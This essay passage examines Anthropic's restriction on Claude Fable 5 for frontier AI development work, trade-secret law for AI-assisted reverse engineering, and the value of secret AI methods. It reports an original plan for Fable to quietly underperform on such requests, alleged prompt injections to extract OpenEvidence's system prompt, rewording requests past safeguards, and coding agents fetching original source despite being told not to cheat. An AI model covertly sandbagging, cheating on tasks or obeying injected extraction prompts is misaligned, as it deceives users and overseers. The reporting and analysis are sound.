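A large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect has more reason to comply. Meta decided to pause some tasks involving Claude Code and Codex in case their output got into its training data, which suggests that such companies take the risk of a dispute seriously. Terms alone may therefore hold back only careful developers.

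### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried to reach the careless developers by building a restriction into the product. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners. If Fable 5's automated checks flagged a request about hacking or dangerous biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

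Users got no such notice when they made requests about developing frontier AI models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes Anthropic's original announcement, which said the company would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on these requests without making this visible. The announcement's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's main training), systems that split training across many chips, and the design of AI chips.

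In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic planned to alter users' queries and to "steer" the model by changing its internal activity while it runs. Fable would still answer, but less well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that looked like distress, but the launched version didn't increase signs of distress.

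Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, including all the affected traffic, the limit would apply to 30% of their traffic. AI developers probably send more traffic than the average customer, so the true share may be lower.

The announcement was on page 13 of a 319-page document, but researchers soon noticed it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". According to Fortune (2026), critics thought a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user it won't.

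A hidden limit can make research results unreliable. Suppose a university team asks Fable to program a new way of dividing training among chips, and its code runs 5% slower than the old method. The team can't tell whether the idea is bad or the limit has made the code worse, so it might abandon a good idea or publish a false result. Even researchers the limit never affected would have reason to doubt any disappointing answer from Fable.

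The next day, Anthropic announced it would make the restriction visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology to Wired for making "the wrong tradeoff" and its explanation for hiding the limit. Anthropic said users can probe a visible safeguard, for instance by rewording a request until it gets through, so the company needs time to make it robust. It said a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which let Anthropic release Fable sooner and with few false positives.

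### How the restriction works in Fable 5.2

The restriction still applies to Fable 5.2, but flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives examples of restricted work: distributed training systems, AI chip design, and kernels (small programs that do the heavy computation) for certain non-standard chips.

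In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal labeled "frontier_llm" unless they have set up another model to take over.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a coding agent could trigger the restriction by opening a file the user never mentioned.

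Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for these checks. Its *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the restriction, but says that false positives were few as of September 2026. Anthropic charges for these refusals to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A researcher blocked by mistake also pays, and pays again if another model answers.

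Even if the checks rarely flag harmless requests, these mistakes could make up a large share of the refusals. If the checks flag 300 requests in a million, the proportion Anthropic estimated for the original limit, and wrongly flag one harmless request in 10,000, about 100 of the 300 would be mistakes. Most customers would never notice, because the harmless requests that look most like frontier AI development come from AI researchers.

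Fable's safeguards as a whole can interfere with ordinary programming much more often. At launch, they interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over those attempts. Anthropic doesn't break this figure down by type of safeguard, and the cybersecurity checks may account for most of it.

Willison welcomed the change to visible limits but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development. Defensive cybersecurity researchers can apply for fewer restrictions on Opus, and Anthropic plans to consider wider access for cyberdefence and biology research. Its help page lists no similar plan for AI research.

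### Does the restriction slow AI, or only Anthropic's rivals?

Anthropic says it worries about speeding up AI development as a whole. It is particularly concerned about helping other developers build dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It also argues that automatic checks avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Understanding AI infers that Anthropic was especially worried about rivals in China.

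The evidence at launch provided only limited support for this argument. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 wasn't close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. But a model that can't replace a researcher could still save a rival months of engineering. A company might also want safeguards in place before its models speed up research much more.

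The restriction doesn't apply to Anthropic's own staff, who use the model in their research. If Anthropic has the leading model, restricting its customers does little to slow the most advanced work and mainly helps the company stay ahead.

In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse restriction, in which the lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI development but everyone else could. He argued that "by definition" the frontier would then not advance. That claim is too strong, because the leading lab could still make progress without the model, and another lab could use the model to overtake it. But a lab whose main aim was to slow AI down would have reason to restrict itself too. Anthropic could reply that restricting itself would give the lead to less careful developers.

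Mowshowitz thinks the restriction may be partly competitive and partly about safety. He considers it legitimate either way, but thinks the mistake was hiding it. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepts that Anthropic has the power to use visible safeguards, though they can frustrate users, but he objects to the hidden limit.

The restriction probably does the most harm to developers without a strong model of their own. OpenAI and Google can use their own models to write training software, so they lose little without Fable. A university or small company that trains open-weight models may have no equally good substitute. This gives a company with a leading model some power over who can compete with it.

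Some safety research needs the same software, for example to repeat Anthropic's experiment with models trained to write insecure code. Anthropic says its checks should not affect the vast majority of AI research. This is plausible for experiments on small models, since the company's examples mostly concern large-scale training, but less plausible for outside research on how larger models behave.

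### How much can the restriction slow a determined rival?

Ordinary engineering and the development of rival models often use the same code. Suppose a hospital group uses 64 chips to train a model that reads medical scans. The group needs software that divides the work among the chips, combines their results and recovers when one fails. A rival could use much of the same software to train a language model. Automatic checks can't detect what a customer will do with the code, so they have to predict it from the request and the surrounding files.

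A rival could hide its purpose by asking for one component at a time and leaving out the rest of the project. But the agent would then be much less useful, because it couldn't read the whole codebase or test how the parts work together. The restriction therefore hinders the rival even if it never triggers a refusal. Anthropic could also make evasion harder by looking for patterns across all of an account's requests.

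The weaker model can still help a rival a lot. At launch, Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. The gap was larger on the hardest tasks in another test, FrontierCode, where Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The current substitute, Opus 5, sped up a small language model's training in Auto-Research Arena.

Suppose a rival could build a training system in 10 weeks with Fable or 13 with Opus 5. If the checks flagged all of its work, the restriction would delay the rival by three weeks. If they flagged a fifth of the work, and that part was no harder than the rest, the delay would be about four days.

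A rival could also use another company's model. That company's terms may forbid the same work, but the rival needs only one supplier that doesn't notice or doesn't object. Or the rival could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can check its requests or cut off its access. Such models are some months behind the best closed ones.

A restriction on a model works best while that model is far ahead of every unrestricted alternative. A developer can get stronger protection by not selling its best model to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but it loses the income from those sales.

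### Why the restriction doesn't protect a particular secret

Anthropic says the checks screen for topics such as distributed training. They don't determine whether a customer's code resembles one of Anthropic's own secret methods. A rival could therefore find such a method with Opus 5, or with Fable if the request didn't look like frontier AI development.

A more specific check could give the secret away. Suppose a lab has secretly discovered that it can train models more cheaply by starting with short documents, and its public model refuses to help with that idea but helps with others. A rival with 50 ideas could ask for help with each one and see which one the model refuses. In the earlier example, knowing which idea worked saved the rival up to $49 million. A restriction on the whole topic doesn't reveal which idea works, because it blocks good and bad ideas alike.

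The restriction on AI development also doesn't protect companies in other industries. Anthropic's terms don't prohibit a rival of the payments company from using Fable to write a competing fee calculator, because the rival doesn't compete with Anthropic.

Fable's cybersecurity checks block attempts to rebuild a compiled program, which may accidentally give such companies a little protection. But a rival would lose little by using Opus 4.8 instead. On 166 of ProgramBench's programs, Opus 4.8 passed 79–88% of the hidden tests, depending on how many sessions it had, compared with 84–93% for Mythos 5.

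## What does the law protect when a model does the rebuilding?

US and EU law allow a rival to work out a secret method by studying a product it obtained lawfully, or to discover the method independently. Neither makes an exception for rivals that use AI. The owner can sue over theft, but courts haven't decided whether a method still counts as a secret if a cheap model could have found it.

### What counts as stealing a trade secret

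A trade secret must have value because others don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Under the U.S. Code, "improper means" of getting a trade secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying, and breaking a duty to keep the information secret. They don't include reverse engineering or independent derivation (arriving at the same information without taking it from the owner).

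For example, a rival would break the law if it bribed an engineer at the payments company for its rounding rule, but not if it worked out the same rule by running 500 payments through a copy of the software it had bought.

The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has similar rules. Under Article 3, which appears in *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, a rival may discover a secret independently or learn it through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public or lawfully in the rival's possession. The person in possession must also be free from any "legally valid duty" to limit what they learn. This condition plainly applies to a customer who received a test copy under a confidentiality agreement, but it is less clear whether it also applies to a product that anyone can buy.

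### Telling a secret to a chatbot

A company can lose trade secret protection by giving the secret to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential. In January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a claim by Rebecca Trinidad, who said OpenAI had taken frameworks for AI systems that she had developed in ChatGPT. The court wrote in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* that she had shared the frameworks with a company "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information".

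Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output, but the judge answered that owning information doesn't make it secret. Trinidad also argued that the terms were too unfair to bind her. The judge held that this didn't matter, because the question was whether she had taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. She can't bring the same claim again. This was an easy case, since Trinidad had no lawyer and hadn't alleged that she took any protective measures.

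A company is in a stronger position if it has a business contract that bars the provider from training on its data or disclosing it. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) likens such a contract to an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. It is an open question whether the contract is enough by itself. A court would probably also ask which employees could use the tool and what the company had told them not to enter.

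The case is harder when an employee pastes secret code into a personal account against company rules. The law requires only reasonable measures to keep the code secret, so a company that trained its staff and gave them an approved tool would have a better argument than one that ignored the practice.

### What copyright and patents add

Copyright and patents protect different things from trade secret law:

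| | Trade secret | Copyright | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Valuable secret information, including methods | The code as written, but not the method | A new invention that isn't obvious |
| May a rival use a method it reverse engineered? | Yes | Yes, in its own code | No |
| May a rival use a method it invented independently? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How long it lasts | Until the secret becomes known | Decades | 20 years |
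| What the owner has to reveal | Nothing | Little or nothing | How the invention works |

Copyright would stop a rival from copying the mapping company's code for choosing hubs, but the rival could write its own code that chooses them in the same way. A patent on the method would stop a rival from using it even if the rival had developed it independently. In return, the company would have to publish the method, and any coding agent could then read it. The company would also have to detect infringement, which is difficult if a rival runs the method only on its own servers. And it might not get a patent, since US courts reject patents on abstract ideas, including some algorithms.

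Companies that rely on AI for their research have another reason to choose secrecy, because trade secret law may be the only protection left for what the AI produces. The legal scholar Sprankling explains in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* that an invention made by AI can't be patented in the US unless a person contributed significantly, and that a work AI generates alone gets no copyright.

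A company that keeps a method secret risks a rival reinventing and patenting it. US law gives the company a defence if it had already used the method commercially for at least a year, but the company would have to prove that use.

### Rebuilding a program the rival bought

If a rival lawfully buys a program and has an agent test it and write a copy, the agent's work is reverse engineering, which US trade secret law permits. But *The Secret Formula* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, warns that using targeted prompts to make an AI recreate a trade secret could be misappropriation. Its main example, though, is a case about copying an online database, which is a weak guide to how a court would treat a purchased program. The firm also thinks a court could find that a model had lawfully reverse engineered a secret it had never seen, if the person using the model had acted properly.

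Many software licences forbid customers to reverse engineer the product. A rival that does so anyway may be in breach of contract, and the dispute is over whether it has also stolen a trade secret. This matters because a contract binds only those who agreed to it, while a trade secret claim can also reach another company that later uses the method.

Some older software cases suggest that a customer who breaks a contractual ban on reverse engineering has stolen a trade secret. According to Rutgers, its law professor Camilla Hrdy argues that federal law overrides any state law that would turn lawful reverse engineering into theft. A software company could reply that the federal statute treats breach of a duty to maintain secrecy as improper. But a promise not to look for a secret isn't obviously a promise to keep one, so Hrdy seems to have the better argument when the customer never received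 the secret in confidence.

Copyright raises a separate problem if the agent decompiles the program, because decompiling copies the code. US courts have accepted such copying as fair use when it was the only way to reach parts of a program that copyright doesn't protect. An agent that only runs the program and compares outputs avoids this problem.

### Questioning a service that forbids it

OpenEvidence, which sells an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, filed three lawsuits that might have established how far a rival can go in querying an online service. The company accused competitors of trying to extract its system prompt, the hidden instructions for how the model should respond, and called the prompt one of its "crown jewels".

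It sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian company, on 26 February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports the allegation that Pathway posed as a medical provider in Florida and made dozens of "prompt injection" attacks. In one alleged example, the user asked about a drug's side effects, then told the model to ignore the question and asked for the system prompt.

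In June 2025 OpenEvidence filed similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health. All three cases are now over:

- **Pathway:** OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after Doximity bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity.
- **Veracity Health:** The two companies reached a settlement that month, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports.
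- **Doximity:** The companies, which had sued each other, settled in October 2026, as reported by Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

None of the suits therefore ended in a judgment on whether extracting a system prompt is theft. Lawyers from Weil, Gotshal & Manges set out the possible arguments in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A competitor could argue that it only asked the model questions and received answers, which resembles reverse engineering. OpenEvidence could argue that its terms prohibited prompt injection and that it had trained the model to resist such attempts. The alleged false identity would have weakened Pathway's position, because misrepresentation is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret whether or not AI is involved.

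Older cases show that courts can object to how someone gathers information even when each step looks lawful. In 1970 a federal appeals court found that photographing a half-built factory from the air could be improper, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* recounts. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website where anyone could ask for one, and another appeals court held that they had wrongfully acquired the database. The same court said in 2024 that automated collection may be "perfectly legitimate" in some cases.

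These rulings leave the recruitment company's position uncertain. A rival needs only six queries to recover its scoring formula, far fewer than the millions involved in collecting quotes. If the company's terms forbid reverse engineering, it could sue for breach of contract. A trade secret claim would be harder, although Hrdy notes in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that courts have been more willing to find data scraping improper when the terms explicitly prohibit it. AI companies' bans on using their services to build competing models also raise the question of whether breaching such terms is improper under trade secret law.

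### Working from leaked code

A company that knowingly uses stolen code is liable even if someone else stole it. An accidental leak is more complicated. After Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026, programmers used AI tools to rewrite it in Python and Rust.

Under the U.S. Code, a person who gets a trade secret by accident can still be liable for using it if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was a trade secret and that they had it only because of a mistake. This must have been true before they materially changed their position, for instance by investing in a product based on the secret. Anyone who downloaded Claude Code because of news about the leak would have known.

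But trade secret protection ends once the information is generally known. Sprankling notes that a California appeals court has suggested a secret could survive being posted online if the posting was "sufficiently obscure or transient". The Claude Code leak was neither, so Anthropic would probably struggle to claim that the designs visible in the code are still secret. A company whose code was leaked to one small forum and taken down an hour later would have a much better case.

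The leak didn't end Anthropic's copyright. Translating a program into another programming language while consulting the original can infringe copyright, much as translating a novel can. A low similarity score between the two programs wouldn't prove that the new one was written independently. Copyright wouldn't stop anyone from using methods learned from the code, and it might not cover any parts that Claude wrote with little human contribution.

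The owner of a leaked secret also has to show that the rival received or used it. A judge dismissed xAI's claims that OpenAI had benefited from secrets taken by former xAI employees. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI received or used the secrets. If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that its methods were inside OpenAI's systems, which would have been difficult.

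Records kept by AI agents may make some thefts easier to prove. In May 2026 a federal court in California granted the marketing company Capconvert a preliminary injunction against a former employee. The evidence included what appeared to be a prompt to an AI agent, according to *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026).

### Do clean rooms work with AI?

In a clean-room rebuild, one team studies the original program and writes a description of what it does. A reviewer removes anything taken from the code. A second team, which has never seen the original, then writes a new program from the description. Companies used this procedure in the 1980s to make computers compatible with the IBM PC.

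Coding agents can do both jobs. One agent writes the description, and another starts a new session with only that description in its workspace. The second agent also needs to work without internet access, because agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment often looked up the original source code even when told not to cheat.

Starting a new session doesn't erase what the model learned in training, though. If its developer trained it on the original program, the second agent isn't like a programmer who has never seen the code. Such training is almost certain for popular open-source software and unlikely for code that has never left a company. For leaked code, it depends on when the model was trained. A rival that used a model trained before the Claude Code leak of 31 March 2026 could show that the model hadn't learned the code from the leak. With a newer model, the rival might not be able to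 find out whether it had.

In a US copyright case, the owner has to show that the defendant copied the work, often by proving that the defendant had access to it and that the two works are similar. It isn't settled whether a model's training should count as access. A rival can reduce the risk by checking the new code for long passages that match the original and keeping records of every file and prompt the second agent received. If a long, distinctive passage matches, those records may not help much, because the model could have memorised it.

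A clean room also doesn't make it lawful to use a stolen secret. Suppose a rival gets the mapping company's code from a thief, and the rival's first agent writes, "Choose the hubs in this order." The second agent could write new code from that sentence without copying a line, but the rival would still be using the stolen method. A clean room works best when the first team had a right to study the original.

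### Reinventing the method from public papers

A rival may use a method that its agent derives from public papers, unless someone has patented it. US law permits independent derivation, and EU law permits independent discovery. Lawyers at Weil, writing in Chambers, think courts might come to treat some AI-assisted copying as improper, but they call that outcome "far from inevitable".

The parties are more likely to disagree about whether the work was independent. In Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiment, a prompt of 32 tokens was often enough to pass on a good training method. If a former employee of the mapping company wrote a prompt like that from memory, the agent's method wouldn't be independent, even if every document it read was public. The rival would have to show where the idea in the prompt came from. Engineers are also allowed to use general skills from an earlier job, and it can be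 hard to tell whether a short hint is general skill or a trade secret.

### Is it still a secret if a model could find it in an afternoon?

Information is a trade secret under federal law only if it is not "readily ascertainable" by proper means. This requirement matters most to a rival that took a method improperly, because the owner's trade secret claim fails if the method was readily ascertainable. A rival that reinvented the method doesn't need to show that doing so was easy, because independent derivation is lawful however hard it was.

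Suppose a former employee gives a rival the mapping company's secret rule for choosing hubs. At trial, the rival's expert gives a coding agent some public papers on route planning, and the agent produces the same rule in an afternoon for $50. Should the mapping company lose the case?

Sprankling gives the main argument that courts should consider what AI can do. Most courts look at the "degree of time, effort, and expense" needed to get the information. They have so far judged this by what people can do, but he thinks they will inevitably come to judge it by what AI can do. In one case, a fireworks company's list of possible customers qualified as a trade secret partly because the company had spent hundreds of hours making phone calls to find them. An AI system could now probably compile such a list quickly, so he thinks it might no longer qualify.

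The policy argument for this view is that trade secret law exists to encourage people to develop valuable information, so it has little reason to reward them for something anyone can get easily. IPWatchdog notes that an AI-based standard would simply make it harder for information to qualify as a secret. It predicts that courts will treat information in public sources the same way whether AI or a person finds it, but as of April 2026 it had found no reported decision on the question.

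*What Is Ready Ascertainability?* (Graves, 2025) offers a narrower definition that could favour the mapping company. Graves would ask whether someone could easily collect the information from several public sources, and whether people in the field would recognise that those sources together disclose it. If the papers contain each part of the hub rule and the agent only combined the parts, the rule is readily ascertainable. If the agent had to invent a step that none of the papers contain, it did more than collect information. Graves doesn't discuss this example, but his definition suggests that the agent's speed shouldn't decide whether the rule is readily ascertainable.

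A traditional rule also helps the company. Under the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of US law, a secret isn't readily ascertainable just because someone could reconstruct it from scattered references. Sprankling accepts that this rule made sense when people had to do the reconstruction, but argues that it doesn't when a machine can do it quickly. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend is more confident that the existing tests will still protect valuable secrets from generative AI.

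If the law develops as Sprankling expects, it could encourage theft. A rival could steal a method today and hope that an AI agent could derive it by the time of the trial. Owners might then spend more on security and less on research. Weil's lawyers see the same danger in an endless race to improve protective measures.

### Does easy reverse engineering count?

A related dispute is whether information can be a trade secret if it is easy to reverse engineer. This affects secrets like the payments company's rounding rule, which isn't in any public paper but which an agent can find by testing the product. Weil's lawyers write that information that is relatively easy to reverse engineer has historically not qualified as a trade secret. Graves thinks that courts that reason this way often confuse "easy to reverse engineer" with "readily ascertainable", and that the second term should refer to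 public sources, not to what someone could learn by taking a product apart.

Courts have differed on whether a defendant can rely on reverse engineering it never did. In 2017 a federal court in Wisconsin found no trade secret in an air cleaner part, based on testimony that someone could reverse engineer it. In 2009 a Texas court allowed similar testimony but remarked that the defendants' failure to do the reverse engineering would "quite forcefully undercut" that testimony. If courts follow the Wisconsin case, cheap coding agents could weaken the protection of many products already on sale, even against a rival that bribed an employee to get the secret.

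The result may also depend on where the owner sues. California left the "readily ascertainable" requirement out of its state law, but a federal claim would still have to meet it. The EU definition, as summarised by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, excludes information that is "readily accessible" to people who normally deal with that kind of information. A court could read "accessible" to cover only information that already exists somewhere, which would favour an owner whose method a model can derive but nobody has written down.

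### What would a fair test look like?

The expert's demonstration in the mapping case could easily mislead a court. The expert already knows the secret and might choose the three relevant papers out of thousands, or ask a question that gives away part of the answer. Detailed hints greatly improved models' results in Zhao and colleagues' forgetting experiments. Trials also often take place years after the theft, when much stronger models are available.

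A fairer demonstration would use a model that was available when the rival took the secret. The agent would get a neutral description of the problem and have to find the papers itself, and the expert would report every failed attempt. Sprankling points out that the owner bears the burden of proof and may have to show that no public system could produce the information from a similar prompt. The owner could support its case by running such a test and documenting the failures.

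The court should also consider the time and money needed to find out which answer is right. In an afternoon, an agent might list 50 ways to make AI training cheaper, including the one a laboratory is keeping secret. If only large training runs can show which one works, a rival would still need a lot of time and money to find it. It would be odd to call that secret readily ascertainable just because it was on the list. The payments company couldn't make the same argument, since a rival can check a rounding rule in seconds.

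## How much is a secret method still worth?

Coding agents make many secret methods less valuable because rivals can match them sooner. But even a short lead can be worth a lot to a company with many customers.

### Profit per month and months ahead

A simple way to value a secret method is to multiply the extra profit it brings each month by the number of months until a rival matches it. Suppose the mapping company's way of choosing hubs earns it an extra $1 million a month. The secret is worth $36 million if the first rival takes 36 months to match it, but only $6 million if that takes six months. This estimate ignores interest and assumes that the company loses all the extra profit as soon as one rival catches up.

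How long the secret lasts depends partly on whether copying it pays. A rival will rebuild the method if it expects to gain more than the work costs. Suppose newer methods will make this one obsolete after 36 months, and a rival that had it would earn an extra $300,000 a month until then:

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time to rebuild the method | 24 months | 6 months |
| Cost of rebuilding it | $5 million | $1 million |
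| Rival's gain in the remaining months | 12 × $300,000 = $3.6 million | 30 × $300,000 = $9 million |
| Does copying pay? | No | Yes |
| Value of the secret to its owner | $36 million | $6 million |

The agents save the rival $4 million but cost the mapping company $30 million. Most of that loss comes from the time the agents save. If they had made the work cheaper but no faster, the rival would still have copied the method, but only after 24 months, and the secret would have been worth $24 million.

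The company also has to consider how much the method cost to find. Research that cost $10 million was a good investment when the secret lasted 36 months, but it would be a bad one if the secret lasted six. But agents can also make the company's own research cheaper. If they cut the cost to $2 million, the method is worth finding even for a six-month lead.

### Imitation before coding agents

Copying was already common when it was much harder. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products from industries such as chemicals, drugs and electronics. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. Rivals still copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

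If copying a method costs 65% as much as finding it, a rival would have to spend $6.5 million to copy one that cost $10 million to find. For software, the share can be far lower, partly because the 1981 figures include the cost of building factories and starting production. Cloudflare spent about $1,100 on model usage to rebuild most of Next.js. A secret method for training large AI models is more like the products in the 1981 figures, because a rival may have to pay for expensive tests to find out whether its copy works.

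### Do the leading AI models owe more to secrets or to scale?

An AI company could be ahead because it has better methods or more computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to separate the two causes. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

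They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a result while holding the others fixed. If y is a model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, their equation is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(training computation) + period + company + remainder.

The left-hand side, called the log odds, rises with the score. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the company term measures how much better one company's models do than their size and date would predict. The remainder is what is specific to one model.

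Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.789, so ten times as much computation would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. They can also express a company's advantage as extra computing power. DeepSeek's company term is 0.282, so a typical small developer would need about 10^(0.282/0.789), or 2.3, times as much computing power as DeepSeek to get the same score. The two largest advantages, Nvidia's and Microsoft's, are both about 60-fold.

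Scale mattered most at the frontier. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, scored 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part, scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much computation. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale, and summarise the share at the frontier as 80–90%.

Private techniques mattered more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and company-specific advantages contributed about as much to that drop as progress across the field. Within a single company, a model near the top of the range could get 41 times as much out of its computing power as one near the bottom.

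A secret method can be very profitable even if it explains little about who has the best model. If a method cuts the computing power needed for training by a factor of 2.3, its owner can spend $100 million to train a model that would cost others $230 million.

### What the regression can't separate

The company term includes much more than secret methods, since a company may also have better data, better engineers or a stronger model to learn from. For instance, the small Phi models were trained partly on text written by other models, which may explain some of Microsoft's large advantage.

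The regression can also attribute a secret method's benefit to other factors. Mertens and colleagues calculate each model's training computation from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. If a company found a way to get twice as much work out of the same chips and used it to train a larger model, the improvement would count as scale. If rivals soon discovered the same method, some of the benefit would count as shared progress. The regression has a single term for each company over the whole period, so most of the benefit of a secret that helped only one of a company's models would end up in the remainder.

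Scale may matter less for the largest models than the overall figure suggests. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times as much computation added only 0.467 to the log odds. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase in computation would explain about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point rise between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, instead of all of it. This estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only 61 models.

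The computation figures for many closed models are outsiders' guesses, but the main pattern remained when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. They also excluded ten reasoning models, which use extra computation when they answer. Including these lowered the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, but scale was still the largest factor.

### How much do AI labs' secrets matter?

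Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". The main evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company would teach you about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future from outside.

That estimate is for someone who wants to make AI safer, and Buck considers algorithms the least important part of what insiders know. A rival that wants to cut training costs might value the same information much more. Buck also gives examples of secrets that mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published the rule. OpenAI also kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months.

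Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Copying a secret method can be quick. A small academic team that knew only the general design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, came close to matching it within seven months. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of o1's release, sometimes with much less computation.

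But Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold disadvantage. The leading labs can copy good ideas from smaller ones too. Even a lab that instantly understood a new method might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so even with copying, they still have to find out what works. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps more, and may cut a lab's computing needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

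Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model. Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately, but someone who learns a better training method can improve every model they train. For example, a rival that had learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication could have made each of its later models more useful.

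If algorithms keep improving at the rate RAND cites, about threefold a year, a lab whose methods are six months ahead gets about 1.7 times (√3) as much from its computing power. A lab with the older methods would have to spend about $1.7 billion on training to match what the leading lab gets for $1 billion. The difference of about $700 million is the value of everything the leading lab learned in those six months, not of one secret.

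### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic evidently thinks that some of its information would help competitors. Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR reviewed internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

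METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed important evidence it couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

This is only weak evidence that the information is valuable, since Anthropic would lose little by removing too much. If METR's estimate is right, newer methods may replace Anthropic's current ones sooner, so a rival would gain less by stealing any one of them. The most valuable secret might then be how Anthropic uses AI to find new methods so quickly.

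### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as today's best open-weight model. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and the lag was 93 days. It was 64 days when the model's weights came out, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

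Epoch AI has calculated an average lag for 2026 with its own index of general ability. For cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, has compared open and closed models, as has Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lag depends on the skill and on which models they compare:

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
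| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, US open-weight models only | Amazon Ergo | About 6 months |
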